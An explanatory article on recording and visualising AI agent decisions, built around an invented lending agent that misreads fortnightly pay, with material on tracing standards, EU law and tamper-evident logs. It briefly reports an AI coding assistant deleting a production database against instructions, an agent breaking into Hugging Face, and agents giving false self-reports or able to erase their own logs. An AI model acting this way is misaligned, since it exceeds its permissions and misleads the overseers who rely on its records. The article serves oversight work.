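# Logging and Visualising AI Decisions So That People Can Find Faults and Propose Changes

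## What a decision log is and who reads it

A decision log is a record of what an AI system received, what it did and what it produced, written in time order as the events happen. People use it to check single decisions, find faults in the system and argue for changes. Logging is much older than AI. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a log as a record of the events in an organisation's systems and networks, and its *audit log* entry adds that the record is chronological and covers who had access and which operations took place. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, a final-draft international standard, sets out common requirements for logging events in AI systems, for use alongside a risk management system.

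The systems concerned include scoring models, which turn a few inputs into a number; language models, which generate text; and agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps, using tools such as a browser, files or other programs. Logs matter most for agents because, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out, a wrong decision at step 7 of a run may only become visible at step 50, and many failures never show in the final output.

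### An invented lending case

In an invented example, a lender uses an agent to handle loan applications. An applicant submits a payslip showing 1,500 euros for a fortnight, and the agent records that amount as monthly income. A year has 26 fortnightly paydays, so the true monthly income is 1,500 × 26 / 12 = 3,250 euros. The applicant's loan repayments are 650 euros a month. To score an application, the lender starts at 60, subtracts 1 point for each percentage point of the debt ratio (repayments as a percentage of income), and adds 2 points for each year in the current job. Approval requires a score of at least 30.

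| Invented case | As the agent recorded it | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly income | 1,500 euros | 3,250 euros |
| Monthly repayments | 650 euros | 650 euros |
| Debt ratio | 43.3% | 20% |
| Years in the job | 4 | 4 |
| Score | 60 − 43.3 + 8 = 24.7 | 60 − 20 + 8 = 48 |
| Outcome | refused | approved |

The refusal is one wrong result, and the fault is the defect that caused it. Of the 2,000 applications in the invented lender's log, 120 came with fortnightly payslips, and the agent misread all 120. The misreading multiplies each of these applicants' debt ratios by 26/12, or about 2.17. This does not affect an applicant with no debts, but it can turn a comfortable pass into a refusal for someone with moderate debts. Finding out how many of the 120 were wrongly refused requires searching the log.

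### Traces, spans and the decision path

A log of 2,000 applications is hard to read as one long list because the events of different cases are mixed together. A trace is the linked record of all the steps taken for one task or decision. Each timed step, such as a call to a model or a tool, is called a span. OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, a page from the open-source project whose formats many tracing tools share, explains how spans are linked. Each span carries its start and end times, its own identifier, the identifier of its trace and the identifier of its parent, the larger step it belongs to. Only the root span, which covers the whole operation, has no parent. A program can use the parent identifiers to rebuild the tree of steps, even when the spans come from different machines. If one piece of work triggers another that runs later, a separate link can join the two traces.

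Each span also has a status, which in OpenTelemetry can be error, ok or unset. Unset is the default and means that the step finished without an error. In the invented case, the step in which the agent read the payslip would be unset, because the file opened, the model returned a number and the number went into the income field. Somebody who filters the log for errors would therefore miss this step.

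The decision path is the chain from the inputs through the intermediate steps to the result, as far as anyone can know it. In the invented case, it runs from the payslip to the income field, then to the debt ratio, the score and the refusal. A trace is the best evidence for that path, but the two can differ. The trace shows the order and nesting of steps, and readers have to infer which step influenced which. It usually records nothing of what happens inside a model between the input and the output.

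### A record, an explanation and a self-report

A record shows what happened. An explanation is an account of why the result came out as it did, and it is faithful only if it matches what actually produced the result. People often use the two words interchangeably, which causes trouble even when everybody is honest, because a faithful explanation can still hide a fault. Suppose the invented lender tells the applicant that the debt ratio was too high. That explanation of the score is faithful, since the ratio did lead to the rejection, but it hides the fact that the ratio was calculated from a wrong income. Only the record shows the mistake, because it has the payslip text next to the figure that the agent took from it.

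Readers need to be even more careful with a system's own account of itself. Suppose the agent had added the note "Checked payslip, monthly income confirmed." The timestamped entry would show only that the agent produced that sentence, though it would look like evidence of a check. To find out whether any check took place, a reader would have to look at the spans for tool calls. Written reasoning, the text that a language model produces before its answer, needs the same care because it can leave out what actually led to the answer. Huo and colleagues count an agent's reasoning as part of the recorded run, and there is a good case for keeping it, provided that readers can tell the agent's statements from what its tools returned.

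Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, build that separation into their method. They sort everything in a trace into fixed types (the user's query, tool input, tool output, reflection, error, final response) and keep evidence of what the agent put forward separate from evidence of what came back from its environment. To test what happens without this preparation, they gave a language model the raw trace of an agent answering research questions and told it to explain the run. Human evaluation against the traces found 46% of the 26 resulting narratives plainly unfaithful. Yet 73% of the narratives were rated positively for completeness, so an explanation can look thorough and still be wrong about what the agent did. When the same model wrote from a structured report that the method had first checked against the trace, the evaluation found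 none of 32 narratives unfaithful. The sample is small and the model a light one, so the 46% is a poor guide to stronger models, but the result does show that access to the full record does not guarantee a faithful explanation. Vineis and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can reconstruct from a trace what the system never logged.

### Who reads the log

The user is the person who works with the system's output, which at the invented lender is a loan officer. The officer can open the payslip, see the word "fortnight", override the refusal and report the case. The person the decision affects is the applicant, who will probably get a letter and never see the log, even though the applicant knows best how often the pay arrives. If the letter included "monthly income used: 1,500 euros", the applicant could spot the mistake immediately, whereas a letter that only mentions a high debt ratio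 gives the applicant nothing to check.

Operators run the system from day to day. The loan officer sees one odd refusal, but an operator who searches the whole log can find 120 payslips misread in the same way. An operator can also pause the agent, or send fortnightly payslips to human staff until a developer has made a repair. Developers can change the agent's instructions, its tools or the model, and they need the most detailed view of the trace to know which of them to change. Auditors come from outside the team and do not change the system. They check whether the log is complete, whether the lender's account of a decision matches it, and what the lender did about the errors that people reported.

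These people rarely all work for the same organisation. The provider supplies the AI system, and the deployer uses it in its own work. If the invented lender bought its agent, the lender has the payslips and the complaints, but it is the provider who can change the agent, and the provider may have seen neither. According to Vineis and colleagues, existing work on agent traces mostly serves developers who are debugging, and explanations for end users have had little attention.

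### From a noticed error to a changed system

The work runs in a cycle of recording, showing, noticing, proposing, testing and adopting. In the invented case, the software around the agent records the payslip text and the income figure. A display shows them side by side, and the loan officer notices that they disagree. The officer, or a developer who receives the report, then proposes multiplying fortnightly pay by 26 and dividing by 12. To test this, the developer replays the 120 misread applications, which means running the recorded cases again with the changed system. The developer also replays some of the other 1,880 to check that monthly payslips are still read correctly. If both sets come out right, the lender adopts the change, and the log begins recording decisions by the changed system, which may have faults of its own.

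Each stage depends on the one before. A lender that logs only the final score has nothing else to show the loan officer. If nobody can match a user's report to its trace, the developer has to guess what went wrong, so Huo and colleagues advise organisations to link each report to the recorded run and send it on with that context attached. They also find that developers inspect traces while debugging but rarely turn what they checked into an automated test, so the same fault can return unnoticed.

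### MYCIN and TEIRESIAS

Researchers at Stanford had most of this cycle working in the 1970s. Their program MYCIN advised physicians on antibiotics for infections, using if-then rules from medical experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes the record that MYCIN built during each consultation, called a history tree. Each node stood for a goal, such as identifying an organism, and held the rules that MYCIN had tried for that goal, whether each had succeeded and, if not, why. The tree closely resembles a modern trace with parent and child spans. When MYCIN requested a fact, the physician could type WHY to see the rule that needed it. Typing WHY again moved up to the next goal, and HOW moved down to the rules and answers that had led to a conclusion. The feature began as a debugging aid. As *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts, an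 early command displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, until the group realised that the same rule in English would be useful to a physician.

TEIRESIAS added a way for experts to correct MYCIN's rules. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) reproduces a session from December 1975 in which MYCIN had named two organisms as likely causes of a patient's infection. The expert marked one of them, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, as wrong and said that two others were missing. TEIRESIAS went back through its record of the consultation and displayed Rule 184, which had produced the wrong organism. The expert answered that the rule was sound but should not have applied, because it required the organism's category to be unknown, and the category should have been Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then displayed the two rules that might have supplied this category, each with the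 clause that had failed. The expert judged that both rules were correct but that neither applied to this patient, so he typed in the missing rule, which became Rule 383. TEIRESIAS reran the case from the stored answers, and all three errors disappeared. It filed the new rule with its author, its date, the patient's case and the reason for adding it.

The transcript is impressive, but it was staged. Davis created the bug by deleting an existing rule, and the system recorded him as the replacement's author. He is open about the deletion, and adds that repairing one rule at a time suits a system that is nearly finished. The test covered only the one patient, and Davis writes that he had considered only briefly the difficult problem of how a new rule affects the others.

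Explicit rules made all this much easier than it is with learned models. In TEIRESIAS, rules were what the system recorded, what produced the result and what the expert edited. Human experts had written the rules in terms that other physicians already used, so replaying them in order gave a reasonable explanation. *Explanation* (1980), a draft chapter on TEIRESIAS, says that replaying the arithmetic of a numeric program would explain little of its reasoning, and finds no easy way to make a statistical diagnosis program comprehensible to a physician who does not know the method. Learned models are also numeric programs, and no person chose their numbers. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, contrast them with simple decision models, which a decision maker can understand and justify to others. Even rule-based explanations were limited, because MYCIN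 could display the rule behind a question but, as *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* notes, did not store the justification for the rule itself.

The invented lender's system combines explicit rules with a learned model. Its score can be inspected like any MYCIN rule, and anyone with the log can trace 24.7 back to a ratio of 43.3% and then to an income of 1,500 euros. A language model extracted that income from the text of a payslip, and it contains no rule like Rule 184 to display. The log can record the payslip text and the extracted figure, which is enough for a person to see that the reading is wrong, but it cannot show why the model read the payslip that way. The lender can still fix the fault without changing the model, by giving it a clearer instruction or adding a check on the pay period, and researchers have found ways for users to correct learned models more directly.

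## What to record about each decision

A good way to choose a log's fields is to list the questions its readers will ask. The loan officer at the invented lender will ask which income figure the agent used and where it came from. A developer will ask which model and which instructions were running that day, and an auditor will ask who allowed the agent to refuse people. For each question, the team identifies the value that would answer it, finds where that value exists in the software, and logs it there. Some values exist only briefly, such as the exact text sent to a model, which software usually assembles just before the call and discards afterwards.

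The team can check its list of fields before launch by trying to answer every question about one finished case from the log alone. If somebody has to ask a colleague or open another database, a field is missing.

| Question | What to record | Invented case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What did the model receive? | The exact input text and a reference to the original file | Payslip text, including "fortnight" |
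| What was running? | Versions of the model, instructions, agent and tools | Agent 2.4, instructions 11 |
| Which settings applied? | Temperature, random seed, output limit | Temperature 0 |
| What did the agent look up? | The query, and each document's identifier and version | Nothing |
| What did the tools do? | Name, arguments, and result or error of each call | Scoring tool returned 24.7 |
| On whose authority did it act? | Who gave the task, the limits, and the policy that applied | Permission to decide applications |
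| Did a person approve? | Who, when, what they saw and what they changed | Nobody, before the refusal |
| What changed? | The output, the action, and the state before and after | Application went from open to refused |

### Inputs, versions and settings

Inputs need the most care because the model may not receive what the person submitted. The hypothetical applicant uploads a PDF. One program extracts the text, another places it among the agent's instructions, and a length limit may cut off the end. The log should hold the text the model received and a reference to the original file, so that a developer can compare them to locate a fault. If "fortnight" is in the PDF but missing from the model's input, one of these steps lost it. If the word reached the model, the developer should look at the instructions or the model.

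The model name in a request may not identify the model that answered, because providers often offer a general name that points to whichever version is current. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has separate fields for the requested name (such as `gpt-4`) and the responding model (such as `gpt-4-0613`). If a provider switched versions in March and misreadings began that week, only the responding model's name would reveal the connection. The instructions and tools also change over time. Each needs a version number that leads to a saved copy, because the number is useless once somebody has overwritten the text.

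Settings include the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the random seed. Recording them helps anyone who later wants to replay the case, although according to OpenTelemetry, reusing a seed only makes the same result more likely. The log should also record why the model stopped, because an answer that hit the length limit may be missing its ending.

Agents often search a document store before they answer. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of fields for generative AI, recommends recording at least an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document. That is enough only if documents never change. If the invented lender rewrote its guidance on payslips in June, an identifier logged in April would lead a reader to the wrong text. It is safer to record the document's version or a copy of the passage.

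The log should record each tool call's arguments, its result and the state it leaves behind. The state matters because a tool may return only "OK", and an agent can report success for an action that failed. At the invented lender, comparing the application's status before and after the last call shows whether it changed to "refused".

### Authority and approval

In July 2025, an AI coding assistant on the software platform Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, tried to reconstruct the incident from public reports. He could recover the command and who the assistant was working for, but found no evidence of which policy applied or what the assistant was allowed to do. Replit's internal logs may hold more, but the case shows why a log needs to record the policy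 and permissions that applied to an action as well as the action itself.

Ordinary traces cannot fill this gap. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, study delegations, the standing permissions that people or services give to agents. They prove that, in general, nobody can work out from ordinary logs and traces which delegation an action fell under. In one of their examples, an agent reads a document, searches a Slack channel, reads a second document, posts a draft summary and writes a report, and each action has its own trace. Grouping the actions by time gives one task, grouping them by tool gives two, and grouping them by trace gives five. The records are the same in every case, so they cannot settle which grouping is right. (The shorter example next to the proof does not work, because its two groupings turn out to be identical, but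 the result does not depend on it.)

Mishra and Sharad propose putting a delegation identifier on every event. When an agent passes work to another agent, the new delegation also carries its parent's identifier. Each event records the agent, the person or service it acts for, the resource, and the action in a small shared vocabulary: read, write, share or invoke. A gateway between the agent and its tools creates the identifiers, because an agent's own account of its authority could be wrong. If the gateway cannot find a delegation, it records "unknown", because readers might take a blank to mean that no delegation applied.

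The tests of the scheme used mainly synthetic data. In one simulated workflow, the events of a single delegation were split across a median of 35 causally unconnected groups. One conventional way of grouping events recovered a median of 6% of a delegation's events. Another recovered all of them, but mixed them with events from other delegations. The new scheme separated the delegations perfectly, but this result was guaranteed because the gateway had already labelled every event that passed through it. The scheme misses calls that bypass the gateway, and the simulation gives little indication of how common such calls are in real companies.

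Suppose two officers at the invented lender use the same agent, and one lets it decide applications while the other lets it only draft letters. A delegation identifier would show which task a refusal came from, and so whether the agent was allowed to make it. Approvals need similar detail. An entry that reads "approved by officer 12" is weak evidence that the officer checked the decision if all they saw was a score of 24.7. If the log also records what was on the screen, a later reader can judge whether the officer could have noticed the payslip.

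### The lending case as a trace

Here is a shortened trace of the invented case. The agent's span encloses the four steps, and every span has the status "unset".

```
invoke_agent loan-agent
│   agent version 2.4, permission: decide applications
│
├── execute_tool read_payslip
│     arguments   payslip.pdf
│     result      "Pay period: fortnight. Pay: 1,500.00 EUR"
│
├── chat model-x
│     input       instructions 11 + payslip text
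│     output      monthly_income = 1500
│
├── execute_tool score_application
│     arguments   income 1500, repayments 650, years 4
│     result      debt ratio 43.3%, score 24.7
│
└── execute_tool set_status
      arguments   refused
      result      OK
      state       open -> refused
      approval    none
```

A reader can find the misreading by comparing the `input` field of the `chat` span with the `output` field below. The input has a fortnightly payment, and the output has the same number as a monthly income. The later steps are arithmetically correct, so a check on the scoring tool would find nothing wrong. A developer can also rule out the PDF reader, because its result contains the word "fortnight".

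### The OpenTelemetry conventions

The names `invoke_agent`, `chat` and `execute_tool` come from OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions for generative AI, which are agreed names for spans and their fields. The conventions let a viewer from one company display traces from another company's agent. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* demonstrates these names on a coding assistant. The trace has an `invoke_agent` span at the top, with a `chat` span beneath it for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call.

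OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives each field, or attribute, a requirement level. It requires only two attributes in every case when an application invokes an agent, and the rules for model calls require the same two.

| Level | Examples for model calls and agents |
| --- | --- |
| Required | Name of the operation, provider |
| Required under a condition | Type of error, if the step failed; requested model, if known; agent version, if the application supplies it |
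| Recommended | Responding model, temperature, token counts, reason for stopping |
| Opt-in | Instructions, input messages, output messages, tool definitions |

Software can therefore follow the conventions without recording the model version or any of the payslip's text. For tool calls, Greptime (2026) reports that version 1.41 of the conventions made the tool's name a required part of the span's name. The tool's arguments and results have their own attributes, and OpenTelemetry warns that both may contain sensitive information.

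Message content is opt-in mainly for privacy. OpenTelemetry warns that input and output messages are likely to contain personal data, and that tool definitions can be large. According to *Inside the LLM Call*, the default is to capture metadata such as model names, token counts and durations, but not prompts or tool arguments.

For a lender, leaving content off defeats much of the purpose of the log. The invented `chat` span might shrink to "model-x, 1.2 seconds, 640 tokens in, 9 tokens out, stopped normally". An operator could still find slow steps, failed calls and expensive models, but the scoring tool's arguments would be missing too, and the 120 misread applications would look just like the other 1,880.

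One intermediate choice is to filter or truncate messages, which the conventions allow, although truncation could remove the pay period if it is printed at the bottom of the payslip. The lender could also keep the text in a separate store with stricter access rules and put only a reference in the span, so that most operators could work without seeing anyone's pay.

Content also takes up a surprising amount of space, because the input attribute holds the chat history and an agent usually sends the whole history again with every model call. If each call adds one unit of text, recording every input in full over n calls takes 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 units. For 50 calls that is 1,275 units, about 25 times the 50 units of distinct text. Storing each message once and pointing to it avoids the repetition, but readers then need software that can reassemble the conversation. OpenTelemetry has also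 tried recording each message as its own event, but Greptime reports that long conversations produced too many events and that the events were painful to query.

The conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository for the generative AI conventions. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) dates the move to June 2026, when version 1.42.0 of the core conventions came out, and reports that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. In November, *The Two-Ledger Model* (Acharya, 2026) still gave the generative AI conventions' overall status as "Development", so names can change between versions, and some already have. According to Greptime, version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Someone who searches logs from before and after that change under only one of the names will miss part of the record,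 so it is worth storing the version of the conventions with each trace.

The conventions also cover only part of the field list at the start of this section. *Gen AI* includes attributes for the agent's version, its instructions and its tool results, but none for human approval, delegated authority, a tool's version or the state after an action. A lender that wants to record these has to add its own fields.

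### Recording without rewriting the agent

Adding log statements by hand is slow, and developers forget some. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that adds logging to an agent without changing its code. The package replaces each of the agent's public methods with a wrapper that logs the start, runs the original method, and then logs its completion or an error.

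AgentTrace produces three types of record. Operational records cover method calls, their duration and their results. Cognitive records cover prompts, answers and any written reasoning that the model returns in a marked section. Contextual records cover contact with outside systems such as databases and files. All three share the same basic fields, including a timestamp and the trace and span identifiers, so a reader can match a database query to the model call that led to it.

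The design's operational records hold summaries of arguments and results, which makes faults like the misread payslip harder to find. A summary such as "text, 214 words" would not include "fortnight". The cognitive record of the model call could still preserve that word if the wrapper captures the whole prompt. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the overhead as low but report no measurements, so a team would have to measure it on its own agent.

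They also make sure that a logging failure never stops the agent. That is sensible for customers, but it means that decisions can go ahead without being logged. OpenTelemetry warns in a post from November 2026 that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. The invented lender can check for missing records by comparing its loan database with its log. If the database has 2,000 decisions and the log has 1,940 agent spans, 60 decisions have no trace.

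### How much do existing formats record?

In a May 2026 pilot, Solozobov compared six formats for recording agents. He ran one example trace from each format through his own software to test how fully it could recover seven properties of a decision. A property scored 1 if it was fully recoverable, 0.5 if the evidence was incomplete, and 0 if it was missing or hidden.

| Property | Amazon Bedrock | LangSmith | Anthropic | OpenAI Agents | OpenTelemetry | Model Context Protocol |
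| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Policy applied | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Who the agent acted for | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Limits of its authority | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Model's deliberation | hidden | hidden | hidden | hidden | hidden | hidden |
| Action taken | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
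| Resulting state | yes | no | yes | yes | no | partly |
| Completeness | 85.7% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 85.7% | 42.9% | 42.9% |

The action could be recovered from every example, but the model's deliberation could not be recovered from any of them. The OpenTelemetry example also lacked the policy, the limits of authority and the resulting state. This is consistent with the OpenTelemetry conventions, which have no attributes for these, though Solozobov notes that real systems may store such information in custom fields.

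The percentages are a poor basis for choosing a vendor. Each column is based on a single trace that somebody wrote by hand, with placeholder values, to demonstrate the software. Amazon Bedrock gets credit for the policy because its example includes a step that names one, "refund-policy-v3". Without that step, its score would have been five sevenths instead of six. Solozobov was also the only annotator, and both the list of properties and the software were his own. He acknowledges these limits and plans a study with two annotators and 20 to 50 real traces per format.

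The zeros for deliberation need particular caution because they follow largely from Solozobov's method, which classes model reasoning as "opaque" ("hidden" in the table) in all the formats. His definition of deliberation includes written reasoning, which AgentTrace can record when a model returns it, so it is too strong to conclude that no format can hold any of it. Whether that text is faithful is a separate question. The seven properties are more useful as a checklist that a team can apply to its own traces.

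### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must include events that help people identify situations that may lead to a risk or to a substantial modification of the system. They must also help the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market and help the deployer monitor its operation.

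Article 12 sets out specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For a lending agent, the Act leaves the choice of fields open. Recording only timestamps and model names would be hard to defend if nobody could use the log to identify 120 misread payslips.

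Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control, and Article 26(6) gives deployers the same duty. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that EU financial services law already requires. If the invented lender's provider hosts the agent and controls the log, the lender may have no copy, so the contract should give it access. Six months is also short for a loan decision, because an applicant might not ask for an explanation until the eighth month, after a second lender has refused them too.

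These duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to start in August 2026 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys and lifts. A 2026 amendment moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

Companies that want more detail than Article 12 provides can consult ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for AI logging that is in final draft, the last stage before publication. Following it would not automatically count as compliance with the Act, because the Act gives a presumption of conformity only to harmonised standards whose references the EU has published in its Official Journal.

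### Keeping every trace or only a sample

The cost of storing full traces depends largely on how many a system produces. If each trace took 200 kilobytes, the invented lender's 2,000 traces would take up 400 megabytes, which costs almost nothing to store. A chat service with 10 million conversations a day would produce 2 terabytes a day at the same trace size. Operators of large systems therefore often keep only a sample.

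A random sample can reveal a common fault. In the invented log, 6% of applications have misread payslips, so a sample of 200 would contain about 12 of them, while a sample of 20 would have a 29% chance of containing none. Rare faults are much easier to miss. If a fault affected only two of the 2,000 applications, a sample of 200 would miss both about 81% of the time. Sampling also fails individual applicants, because a lender that keeps one trace in ten will have no trace for nine out of ten people who complain.

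Choosing traces by rule is better than choosing at random only if the rule selects traces that contain the fault. Some systems decide at the start of a trace whether to keep it. OpenTelemetry recommends having certain attributes ready at that point, including the operation, the provider and the requested model, but these are the same whether an applicant's payslips are fortnightly or monthly. Other systems wait until the trace ends and keep those with errors. That rule would discard the traces of all 120 misread applications, because every step finished normally. Keeping the traces of all refusals would catch every applicant whom this fault wrongly refused, but it would miss an agent that overstated incomes, because the wrong decisions would be approvals.

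For decisions about loans, jobs or medical care, it is probably better to record every trace in full and delete parts of the log later, because nobody knows on the day of a decision which applicants will complain or which steps will turn out to contain a fault. A lender, for example, could keep the full text for as long as people can reasonably challenge a decision, then keep only the versions, figures and outcomes, along with the full traces of cases still in dispute. A high-volume service with less at stake could record basic metadata for every case and full content for a random sample, plus any conversation that a user reports while its text is still in temporary storage.

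## Protecting the record and deciding who may read it

If the applicant in the invented lending case complains, the best evidence against the lender is in the lender's own log, where the payslip text includes the word "fortnight". An employee who can edit the log could change that word to "month" and make the refusal look correct. Nobody could detect the change from the log alone. A faulty script can also accidentally alter or lose old entries while moving them to a new database.

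Agents that write their own logs raise the same problem. An agent that can write files may be able to overwrite its log, and one that deletes files to free up space could delete the log too.

### Hash chains

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even one letter gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 32-byte fingerprint whatever the size of the input. Its designers intended it to be infeasible to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

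In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint is computed from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint. The table shows three entries from the invented case, with made-up four-character fingerprints. The last column shows what a checker gets after somebody changes "fortnight" to "month" in the second entry.

| Entry | Text | Fingerprint covers | Stored | Recalculated after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
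| 1 | Application received | Entry 1 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | "Pay period: fortnight. Pay: 1,500.00 EUR" | Entry 2 and 7c1e | a94b | 5e20 |
| 3 | Monthly income recorded: 1,500 | Entry 3 and a94b | 03df | c8a6 |

The checker starts at the top and recalculates each fingerprint. The first matches. The second comes out as 5e20 instead of a94b, so something changed at entry 2. The third fails too, although nobody changed its text, because its fingerprint depends on the second.

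A careful forger could replace a94b with 5e20 and 03df with c8a6, and the file would then pass every check. The chain therefore protects the log only if somebody else holds a copy of the last fingerprint. If an auditor had written down 03df on the day of the refusal, the forged chain would end in c8a6 instead, and the forger could not hide the mismatch.

### Merkle trees

To prove that an early entry belongs to a hash chain of a million entries, the lender would have to hand over all the later entries too, including other people's payslips. A Merkle tree avoids this. A program computes a fingerprint for each entry, joins the fingerprints in pairs and computes a new fingerprint for each pair. It repeats this until only one fingerprint, the root, is left.

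```
             root = hash(P, Q)
            /                 \
     P = hash(a, b)      Q = hash(c, d)
      /       \           /       \
     a         b         c         d
```

Suppose a, b, c and d are the fingerprints of four applicants' traces, and the lender has published the root. To prove that the second trace is in the log, the lender gives the second applicant that trace, a and Q. The applicant computes b from the trace, P from a and b, and the root from P and Q. If the result matches the published root, the trace is the one the lender logged. The applicant sees only fingerprints of the other three traces.

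Doubling the number of entries adds only one fingerprint to the proof. A million entries need 20 fingerprints, because 2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes. The invented lender's 2,000 traces would need 11 fingerprints (352 bytes), which would fit in a printed code at the bottom of the refusal letter. A proof of similar size can show that today's log still contains all of yesterday's.

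### Events that nobody logged

Neither structure can show that an event reached the log or that an entry is true. If the invented agent wrongly logs a monthly income of 1,500 euros, the chain will preserve the error. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial platform that adds SHA-256 fingerprints to traces, and claims that such registers provide "immutable ground truth". The fingerprints can support "immutable", or at least make changes detectable, but they cannot show that the logged information is true.

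Missing entries are a practical problem as well. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took roughly 17,600 actions over five days. Hugging Face wrote afterwards that there were too many for people to piece together manually, and that part of the agent's log was unrecoverable. That summary comes from Brian Kuan, who developed the open-source logging tool described in *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026).

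Halo-record is a small Python package that records an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals as a hash chain. Anyone can check the chain without an account or the vendor's permission. Kuan argues that a log customers can test helps a vendor close the sale, while a vendor that hands over its own logs and asks for trust "breaks the oldest rule in assurance". He has a financial interest in this argument, since he plans to fund the project by running a paid witness service. He admits that most adopters so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

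A witness is a party outside the operator's control that regularly stores the number of records and the latest fingerprint. Zorz explains that without a witness, an operator can delete a day of embarrassing records and rebuild the chain. The check needs no secret key, so anyone who can replace the file can rebuild the chain just as easily after editing or reordering records. Zorz therefore overstates the protection when he writes that a chain without a witness at least proves that nobody altered or reordered the records.

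A witness can only help detect changes to entries that existed when it last stored the two values. If it stores them every hour on the hour, an operator can remove an entry written at 10:05 without detection at any time before 11:00. A witness also cannot reveal actions that the software never recorded.

Recording outside the agent's reach solves part of this problem. With a gateway like the one Mishra and Sharad propose, the agent needs no access to the log. Halo-record normally runs inside the agent, which makes it easy to install with one line of code but places the recorder alongside the software it monitors. Halo-record can also accept records from a gateway, which is safer for an agent that can run its own code.

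The remaining remedy is to match the log against records that other people keep, as well as the lender's own loan database. The model provider's bill, for example, would show how many calls the log should contain. The applicant and the employer still have the original payslip. If the log has "month" where their copies have "fortnight", somebody has changed the log or the software misread the file. But matching proves little when one administrator can edit both sets of records.

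### What privacy costs the person looking for faults

A log that records everything will include sensitive information. The invented lender's traces contain names, pay and bank account numbers. Tool calls may include passwords, and a letter from an employer contains text by somebody who never applied for a loan. EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased, but removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. The lender can reduce this conflict in several ways, but each makes faults harder to find.

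Redaction removes sensitive text before it reaches the log. According to Zorz, halo-record never stores the raw arguments of a call. It stores a fingerprint and a summary, which it redacts by matching common formats for secrets and personal data. This suits passwords and card numbers, which have recognisable formats and rarely explain a fault. A remark about sick leave on a payslip has no fixed format and would probably not be redacted. Income is harder still to handle because it is private but also needed as evidence. Redaction is permanent, so if the lender redacted every amount, a developer could still spot the word "fortnight" but could not work out which of the 120 applicants the lender had wrongly refused.

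A fingerprint can also fail to hide the income it was computed from. If incomes are whole-euro amounts from 1 to 10,000, a program could compute all 10,000 fingerprints almost instantly and see which one matches. Combining each income with a long random value before computing the fingerprint prevents this, as long as the random value stays secret.

Storing the text separately, with only a reference in the span, keeps it out of the main log without destroying it. If the span also holds a fingerprint of the text, a reader can tell whether somebody has swapped the document. However, operators can no longer search the payslips, which is how they would find the 120 cases. The lender could let them run searches that return only case numbers. A search for "fortnight" would then return the 120 case numbers without revealing anyone's pay, but the operator would have to suspect the pay period before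 searching for it.

Encryption with deletable keys works well with a hash chain. The lender encrypts each applicant's text with a separate key and computes the chain's fingerprints from the encrypted text. When the text must be made unreadable, the lender deletes its key. The encrypted text stays in the log and in every backup, so the chain still passes its checks. However, the lender must manage 2,000 keys and decrypt the text before every search, and accidentally losing a key destroys the evidence for that case. Someone could also delete a key to hide a complaint, so the log should record who deleted each key and why.

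The simplest method is a retention limit, where the lender deletes the text after a fixed period, which must be at least as long as the law requires. Retention limits do the most harm when a fault takes a long time to surface. Suppose the 2,000 applications arrived evenly over a year, the lender deletes payslip text after six months, and someone discovers the misreading at the end of the year. About 60 of the 120 misread payslips are left, which is plenty to diagnose the fault, but the lender can no longer use its log to find and compensate the other 60 applicants. It could have done so if it had kept one short field, such as the pay period, but someone would have had to know in advance that the field mattered.

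A lender would probably do best to combine these methods. It could redact passwords immediately, keep payslips encrypted in a separate store, and delete each decryption key once the time for complaints and legal claims has passed. Anyone looking for faults would then lose very little information during the months when most complaints arrive.

### Who may read what

How much privacy the log costs also depends on who can open it. The invented lender might set up access like this:

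| Reader | Can read | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loan officer, as user | Full traces of the officer's own cases | No access to other officers' cases |
| Applicant, as affected person | Inputs, result and reasons in the applicant's own case, with a Merkle proof | The lender removes details about other people |
| Operator | Versions, timings and outcomes of all cases; searches that return case numbers | Has to give a reason before opening a payslip |
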